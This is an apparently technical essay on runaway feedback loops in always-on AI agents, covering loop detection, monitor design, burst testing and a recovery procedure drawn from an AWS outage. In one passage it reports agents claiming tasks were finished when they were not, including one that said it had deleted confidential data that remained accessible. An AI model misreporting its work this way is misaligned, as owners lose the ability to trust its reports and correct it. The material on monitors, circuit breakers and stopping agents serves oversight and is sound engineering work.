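Some metastable failures don't show up as a long queue. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming company, where a program managed a group of servers and required each active one to report regularly. After some servers crashed, others became overloaded and missed their reports. The program put these servers to sleep and started waking replacements. Because servers went to sleep faster than they woke up, the remaining ones became overloaded and missed their reports too. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed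 ones had recovered.

The researchers designed a new manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to start. They proved that this version recovers under their assumptions, but did not report using it in production. They could design the repair without knowing why the servers were missing their reports, as long as they recognised that putting a server to sleep could disturb the others and should wait.

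The theory is most useful when designers know all the connections between the parts, and they often don't. In another incident the paper cites, failed air conditioning made a server overheat. A thermal manager put the server to sleep, and the load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work. Temperature connected the two programs, but few designers would have included it in a model. Agents can have similarly hidden connections, such as a shared rate limit or a memory file that two agents both edit.

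### A possible fault in an agent

Applying the theory to an agent is an analogy that nobody has tested. The example below has a scheduler, an agent and a task list, and software that requests a wake for every open task. Each part reduces its own problem by passing it on:

| Part | Potential | Action that lowers it | Effect on the next part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Number of overdue wakes | It starts the overdue runs | The agent finds that deadlines have passed |
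| Agent | Missed deadlines it has not dealt with | It writes a follow-up task for each one | The list gains tasks that have no wake |
| Task list | Tasks that have no wake | Its software requests a wake for each one | The scheduler has more wakes to handle |

If the counts of overdue wakes, missed deadlines and follow-up tasks are all zero, they stay at zero. After an outage, one late job can start a cycle that continues indefinitely. The overdue wake leads to a missed deadline, which creates a follow-up task, which triggers another wake. If that wake is also late, the cycle repeats. The backlog would shrink if the scheduler ran follow-ups in time or merged several into one run, so this design fault may or may not cause a failure.

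Farahbakhsh and colleagues advise designers to make destabilising actions tentative and postpone them until the rest of the system has recovered. The agent's software could do this by saving follow-ups as drafts while any wakes are overdue. Once the scheduler had caught up, ordinary code could delete the drafts that no longer mattered. For example, it would delete a note to check on a late report if the report had since gone out.

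The proof wouldn't apply to this agent as it stands. It requires that a part never makes its own potential worse, and a model might respond to one missed deadline by creating five more promises it can't keep. The table can help a developer find a dangerous cycle, but guaranteeing recovery would require the software to control what each run may add.

### Simulating a burst cheaply

Even if developers find a fault, they still need to know how large a burst would turn it into a failure. Testing every combination of load, timeout and queue length on a real system would take too long. Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, use a series of tools that become slower and more realistic:

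| Tool | What it includes | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | Average rates of arrivals, completed work and retries | Seconds |
| Simulation | Individual requests, queues and timers | Minutes |
| Emulation | Real network software and machines, with pauses in place of real work | Hours |
| Stress test | The actual service | Hours or more |

The mathematical model tracks the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. For each combination of the two, it calculates the most likely next change. Plotting these changes as arrows shows where the queue tends to empty and where it tends to stay full.

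The example server can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In the simulation, load stayed at 5 requests per second for five minutes, rose to 15 for ten minutes, and then returned to 5 for half an hour. The server remained stuck after the burst when its queue had room for 150 requests, but recovered when the queue had room for only 35.

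The timeout would explain the difference. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up long before they get an answer, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. A shorter queue turns away more requests during the burst, but the server can answer the ones it accepts before they time out.

The emulation also remained stuck with the longer queue, although retries made up a 20% larger share of requests after the burst than in the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues were still looking for the reason. They regard the models that need little compute as a way to choose which stress tests to run, and say the predictions have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them.

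Tests also have to run long enough, or a tester could mistake a slow recovery for a permanent failure. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, a metastable system can eventually leave its bad state by chance, but this takes far longer than its ordinary changes. The paper's tools estimate how long a full queue will take to return to its usual length. In one example, this time rose sharply once the queue's capacity reached about 75 requests.

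### Joining the results of small tests

Besides adding a burst of load, testers can disturb a system through fault injection, which means deliberately causing an error or delay and watching what happens. A single test often fails to reveal a feedback loop because each step of the loop needs different conditions.

*CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2025) joins cause-and-effect steps from separate tests. It runs each test with and without one injected fault. Any further fault that appears only in the run with the injection counts as an effect of the injected fault. If fault A causes fault B in one test, and B causes A in another, the program roughly checks that the conditions of the two tests are compatible, then reports a possible loop.

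In the HBase database, for example, the program joined three tests. In the first, a delay in assigning parts of the database to servers caused errors. In the second, the same kind of error left the load balancer with too few usable servers. In the third, a failing load balancer made the system repeat the assignments, which would add to the original delay. No existing test had all the conditions needed to produce the whole loop.

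The program found 15 previously unknown loops in five systems, and developers had confirmed five of them by the time of the paper. A simpler method that injected one fault and checked whether that fault caused itself to happen again would have missed 11 of the 15. Of the 121 groups of similar loops that the program reported, only 17 were genuine, including two duplicates, and the rest were false alarms. Limiting the search to loops with at most one injected delay reduced the total to 54 groups, 16 of them genuine.

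The same approach might work for agents. One test could check whether a failed database call makes the agent set extra reminders. Another could check whether a pile of reminders leads to more database calls, and a third whether those calls slow the database enough to cause failures. If all three effects appear, the developer should test the whole loop. A model can respond differently each time, so each small test would need several runs.

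### A burst test for an always-on agent

Haeberlen's comparison of two identical copies can be turned into a practical test, though nobody has published results from using it on an agent's own wakes:

1. Make two identical copies of the agent, with the same memory, instructions and pending jobs, and connect them to test versions of their tools.
2. Give both copies the same ordinary external work until their activity settles.
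3. Send one copy a burst of extra email, or make its database unavailable for ten minutes.
4. End the disturbance, but leave in place any reminders, tasks and commands that the agent has created.
5. Continue the same external work and see whether the disturbed copy returns to its earlier level of activity.

The burst must not contain lasting instructions, such as the request that started the relay between Ash and Flux.

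Besides counting wakes, the tester should record the backlog, the tokens used per run and the useful work completed. Recording these throughout the test would reveal swings between quiet and busy periods, which a single reading at the end could miss.

If both copies keep getting busier, the agent probably has an endless loop or too little capacity. If only the disturbed copy stays busy, the likely cause is a metastable failure. If both return to normal, the agent passes the test for bursts of that size.

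The test result depends heavily on the size of the burst. In the wake model, the agent would pass with nine extra wakes and fail with 12. The tester should therefore start with a small burst and increase it until the agent fails or the burst is larger than anything likely to happen in practice.

Each burst also needs to be tested repeatedly. If a burst causes a lasting failure one time in ten, ten tests would miss the problem about 35% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require 29 tests. A simulated clock could shorten the tests by skipping the hours when the agent is asleep, but the test tools must still take a realistic amount of time to respond, because instant responses would give the agent more spare capacity than it has in real use.

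A passing result also applies only to the version tested. A new model may write more follow-up tasks, and a longer memory file may slow each run. Owners should therefore repeat the test after such changes and keep watching the agent while it runs.

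## Detecting and stopping a runaway agent

Most monitoring dashboards show whether a program is running, how quickly it responds, how much work it completes and how often it fails. A runaway agent can look healthy on all of these, because it is busy, it answers messages and its tool calls succeed. The agent's own reports may not help. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues recorded, an agent reported a task as finished when it wasn't. One reported that it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. Owners therefore need to measure where the work comes from, how long it waits and whether it changes anything.

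### Signals to watch

An owner can compute each signal below over a fixed period, such as the last hour. S is the number of self-generated wakes in that period, and E is the number of external wakes.

| Signal | Formula | Data needed | Likely delay | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated share | S/(S + E) | The cause of each wake | About an hour at ten wakes an hour | A quiet night when only timers fire |
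| Estimated gain | Further wakes from a group of runs, divided by the number of runs | Lineage records | Until the follow-ups arrive | A regular check that a person approved |
| Backlog age | Current time minus the creation time of the oldest waiting wake | The queue | Minutes | A job that is waiting on purpose |
| Tokens per completed task | Tokens used, divided by tasks completed | Usage records and an independent check of completion | Hours | One hard task |
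| Repeated actions | Number of times the same call returned the same result in the last W calls | The log of tool calls | A few calls | Checking on a slow job |
| Change in task state | Turns since the task's files or records last changed | Snapshots of the task | Ten turns or more | Long reading before any writing |

In the wake model, most of these signals move sharply after the burst. The self-generated share rises from 40% to 73%. A new wake waits 36 minutes, and the wait grows by six minutes every hour. If each run uses 50,000 tokens, the agent uses about 183,000 tokens per external job instead of 83,000, because it now needs 20 runs to finish 5.5 jobs.

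The gain takes longer to measure. If the number of follow-ups per run follows a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the estimated gain m after n runs is √(m/n). At a gain of 0.8, an hour's 20 runs give a standard error of 0.2, which is barely small enough to show a change from the normal 0.4. To separate 0.8 from the threshold of 0.7 by two standard errors, the owner would need 320 runs, or 16 hours of data. It makes more sense to hold back self-generated wakes as soon as the gain has clearly risen than to wait for proof that the backlog will never drain. Recent runs also make the estimate too low, because some of their follow-ups, such as a reminder set for tomorrow, haven't woken the agent yet.

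Backlog age has a different weakness. It misses unfinished tasks in the agent's checklist, so the owner should track the age of those too.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents that detects changes in task state by comparing fingerprints of the project's files and shared notes. If the model repeats exactly the same response without making any lasting change, the system warns it after three repeats and stops the run after six. If the responses vary but there is still no lasting change, the system only issues a notice every 15 turns, because the agent may be reading or waiting for a long job. The fingerprint should leave out trivial details such as timestamps, because changes in them would look like progress.

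### A cycle that a simple counter misses

Suppose a customer emails an agent about an order that the warehouse has put on hold. The agent alternates between checking the order (A) and messaging the warehouse (B), and sets a reminder at the end of each run:

| Time | Run | What woke the agent | Action | Follow-ups since the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1 | The customer's email | A | 0 |
| 9:05 | 2 | Reminder from run 1 | B | 1 |
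| 9:10 | 3 | Reminder from run 2 | A | 2 |
| 9:15 | 4 | Reminder from run 3 | B | 3 |
| 9:20 | 5 | Reminder from run 4 | A | 4 |
| 9:25 | 6 | Reminder from run 5 | B | 5 |

A rule that checks for the same action several times in a row never fires here. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in the coding agent OpenHands that fires only after four identical actions in a row with identical results. A counter that restarts with each run also detects nothing, because every run contains only one action.

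A lineage count catches the cycle whatever actions the agent takes. If the scheduler allows three follow-ups per external event, it blocks the wake at 9:20. In the records, each of the first five runs caused exactly one further wake, so the estimated gain is 1.

Counting repeats over a longer history also works if the count carries over between runs. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* flags any action that recurs within the last W steps. With a window of two or more, it would raise an alarm at 9:10, when the agent has only checked an order twice. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts each combination of situation and action separately and flags the third occurrence. If the situation stayed the same, this would flag A at 9:20 and B at 9:25, reporting one cycle as two loops. Both methods need exact matches, so they could miss B if the agent reworded its message each time.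 The lineage count doesn't depend on wording, but it would also stop a legitimate check that reschedules itself every five minutes.

Even a good counter fails if the wrong event resets it. In *What 40,000 Autonomous AI Agent Cycles Taught Us About Loop Detection*, the agent Tiamat researched the web for 272 consecutive cycles without producing anything, at a cost of $4.35. A loop detector detected the loop and should have taken away the research tools, but another rule overrode it whenever enough signals about potential customers had accumulated. Fifty old signals that nobody had cleared triggered this override every time. The post is only an illustration, because it appeared under the agent's own name and a Claude model produced the analysis from the agent's logs.

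The agent then read saved files, which the detector treated as harmless. After two such cycles, the loop counter returned to zero and the agent began the research again. The developers made the signals expire after two hours, and the post recommends that only productive cycles reset the counter. The final safeguard, a module meant to repair the agent's code, had been failing silently because its access key was invalid.

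### How well detectors work

George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested four detectors on 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant. The researchers labelled 57 runs as containing a bad cycle, in which the agent repeated work without learning anything new or hit its step limit. The structural methods flag a pattern if its frequency exceeds the mean by a set number of standard deviations. The text-based method compares the outputs of related steps:

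| What the detector looks for | Bad cycles found, out of 57 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One step calling another unusually often | 25 | 525 |
| A sequence of steps recurring unusually often | 50 | About 115 |
| Related steps with very similar outputs | 52 | 267 |
| A recurring sequence, then similar outputs | 49 | About 30 |

Combining the two kinds of evidence removed most of the false alarms. Many of the text-based method's errors came from share prices, because text-comparison software can rate two companies' price histories as similar. The combined detector still raised a false alarm in about 2% of healthy runs. At that rate, the example agent's 240 daily runs would trigger about five false alarms. George and colleagues report results for the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so the detector would probably do worse on new ones.

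A cycle detector can't catch failures that involve no repetition. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested several detectors on 660 customer-service runs, most of which failed because the agent gave up too early. They measured how often a detector would score a random failed run above a random successful one, where 50% is guessing. The combined cycle detector reached 67%, while counting steps reached 72%. A language model judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and its scores ranked them no better than chance. Distances computed from the agent's internal activations did best, at 79%, but most owners of agents that use commercial models can't read these activations.

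A monitor can also score well because most of the runs it is tested on fail. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that flagged 95.5% of a coding agent's failing runs, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. On average it fired about a third of the way through a run. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have given a slightly higher F1 score, which combines the two figures. With a much stricter threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of the failures. A strict threshold suits stopping an agent automatically, while warnings to a person can use a looser one.

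The right threshold also depends on the task. Failed runs of that coding agent contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but in a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs looped more. Chen and colleagues counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a call and got the same result. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Stopping an agent at its first repeat would have ended many runs that succeeded.

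These studies all judged single runs, so they did not test the signals that matter most when separate runs keep waking one another, such as the self-generated share and the gain.

### What to do after an alarm

Telling the agent that it is looping has had mixed results. A prompt ended most of the loops in *RADAgent*, but *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) found that a small model operating a desktop computer repeated the exact same action after 61.5% of such warnings. *CANDID* instead flags repetition with a rule that takes little computation and asks the model to confirm that it is stuck. The software then generates four possible next actions and excludes any that would continue the loop. Together with a stricter check on when a task is finished, this raised the share of completed tasks from 35.3% to 38.8%.

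Blocking a repeated call doesn't stop the model from trying it again. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71% of tasks with a blocker and 70% without one. Training the model on its own loops cut the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, but few owners can retrain the model behind their agent. If an agent ignores a warning, the owner will usually have to end the run from outside.

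### A second agent as monitor

A monitor that uses a language model can detect when an agent is repeating the same reasoning in different words, which a counter of exact repeats misses. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The cognitive companion*, used the same model for the agent and the monitor. After every second step, the monitor checked the agent's recent reasoning and added advice if the agent seemed stuck. This reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops and increased computation by about 11%. On more structured tasks, it had no benefit or made the results worse. These figures are rough because the main experiment had only three runs per condition.

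The monitor's alerts can also wake the agent. Suppose the example agent has a gain of 0.6, just below its threshold of 0.7. A monitor then sends an alert after 15% of the agent's runs, so the agent receives more alerts as it gets busier. Each alert wakes the agent to explain its activity, which raises the gain to 0.75, and any backlog grows instead of draining.

Monitors in current designs can add wakes in other ways. *ClawKeeper* (2026) has an OpenClaw agent schedule its own daily security inspection. One extra wake a day is harmless, but the inspections would stop if the scheduler failed. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a monitor reopens an agent that has gone idle before meeting the agreed requirements. This helps when agents quit too early, but in an emergency the monitor could restart an agent that its owner had just stopped.

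Alerts are safest when they go to a person or a circuit breaker, and never to the agent's own inbox. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025), for example, describes a supervisor that reads another agent's logs from outside, merges repeated events of the same kind within five minutes, and only proposes changes for a person to review. In its one case study, which covered 12 events from a synthetic agent, the supervisor's diagnostic tool failed. The supervisor reported the error, and a person fixed it. Because a monitor can also fail silently, ordinary code should tell the owner when an expected report doesn't arrive.

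### Long work and polling

An agent that runs all night or checks the same thing a hundred times may be doing exactly what its owner wants. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs on research-engineering tasks and more than 1,500 on software tasks, some with time budgets of up to 20 hours. The longer a run had gone without improving, the less likely it was to improve soon, but when an improvement came, it was no smaller than one after a shorter stall. Two runs, for example, had each gone about a tenth of their time budget without progress. The one at 65 points later gained 22.7, and the one at 91 gained 1.0.

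Restarting runs that had stopped making progress did no better than simpler, well-tuned rules given the same working time. A better guide was how far a run's score fell below the scores other models had reached on the same task. Always-on agents rarely have such a comparison, so when one stops making progress, the system should normally ask the owner before stopping it. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) proposes judging any rule for stopping early by both the redundant steps it avoids and the progress it loses.

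Polling, or repeatedly checking whether something has happened, is easier to recognise if the agent declares it in advance. In *Research-Native by Construction*, each long job has a stated purpose, an expected duration and a way to check its progress. The system divides the time taken by the expected duration, so a job expected to take two hours that has run for five has an overrun ratio of 2.5. If nobody stated a duration, the system leaves the ratio undefined instead of treating the job as healthy. *Argus* (2026) also tracks long external jobs separately and stops or reformulates work that repeatedly fails to change any decision or file.

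Often the agent doesn't need to poll. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a small script prompted the agent only when a computing job ended. This saved tokens and made the remaining repetition more suspicious, since routine polling could no longer explain it.

### An outage that didn't end by itself

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in detail how operators rescued a stuck system. At 11:48 pm on 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's automation deleted the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored them by 2:25 am, but customers still couldn't start new virtual servers.

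The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one that it must renew every few minutes. Renewals depended on the DynamoDB database, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours when the database recovered. The program then tried to set up new leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". It also fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the database fault was the trigger and the repeated attempts were the sustaining effect.

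AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After several other attempts to fix the problem, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting selected machines that ran the lease program. The restarts emptied those machines' queues, which shortened processing times enough for leases to succeed. By 5:28 am, every server had a lease.

The delayed work created a backlog of network settings that left new virtual servers without working connections until 10:36 am. Automatic health checks on these servers alternated between failure and success, which overloaded the checking system and caused it to take working capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am and did not restore it until the afternoon. The monitoring system had made the outage worse, and an agent's monitor might do the same.

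Engineers began relaxing the limits on requests at 11:23 am, almost six hours after the leases had recovered, and service for new virtual servers returned to normal at 1:50 pm. AWS planned to add tests of the lease program's recovery and to limit incoming work based on queue length. Operators of agents could take both measures before a failure.

### Why a restart may not be enough

Restarting helped AWS because it emptied the queues that were sustaining the failure. An always-on agent is designed to survive restarts, so the cause of its trouble may survive too:

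| Where the cause may be | What happens after a restart |
|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | They fire again |
| Task lists and memory files | The next run reads them |
| Instruction files | Every run loads them |
| The saved conversation | The agent continues from it |
| Background processes | They may keep running if only the agent's program restarts |
| Messages held by an email or chat service | They arrive when the agent reconnects |

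OpenClaw agents can edit their own memory and instruction files, so a mistaken instruction saved in one run can affect every later run, and restarting the program does not remove it. Restarting can also add work if the scheduler immediately starts every job that came due while the agent was off.

### A recovery order

Nobody has tested a complete recovery procedure for a runaway agent. The order below combines the AWS account, the server experiments and the ways in which agents store work:

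1. Stop new wakes from outside the agent. The owner should disable the scheduler and hold incoming messages at the gateway, or open a circuit breaker that the agent can't close, and also stop any monitor that could restart it. Asking the agent to stop in a chat message is unreliable, because the message may start another run. In *Research-Native by Construction*, a stop command immediately cuts off the model's current response and also stops any runs that the agent has started.

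2. Suspend the current runs, if possible between two calls so that no action is left half done. Blocking new work alone may not be enough, as the suspension experiments on model servers showed.

3. Copy the logs, the queue, the job list, the conversation and the memory files to a place where the agent can't change them. This has to come before any clean-up or restart, which could destroy the evidence of what caused the loop.

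4. Inspect scheduled jobs, background processes, task lists, memory files and instruction files, starting with whatever changed shortly before the trouble began. Lineage records can show which of them kept producing wakes. The owner should also look for runs that started but never ended. *AutoSOTA* (2026), a system that automates machine-learning research, ends a stuck run together with its whole group of processes, so that none keeps running unnoticed.

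5. Discard stale work, but keep promises to people and check whether each action has already happened before repeating it. A record of finished actions should stay in the agent's context. When Chen and colleagues removed the record of the last completed call, Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was there.

6. Restart at a low rate, with self-generated wakes still on hold. The example agent can safely handle fewer than 4 external wakes an hour even if its gain returns to 0.8, so the owner could begin with 3 an hour and deal with the other messages by hand. AWS similarly held back background work for its Lambda service during the outage so that requests needing an immediate answer could go first.

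7. Allow a few self-generated wakes and watch before restoring the rest. At 3 external wakes an hour and a gain of 0.4, the agent makes only 5 runs an hour, so even a rough estimate from 20 runs takes four hours. The owner should also wait until each regular job has run at least once, because a weekly job that caused the loop could look harmless for six days.
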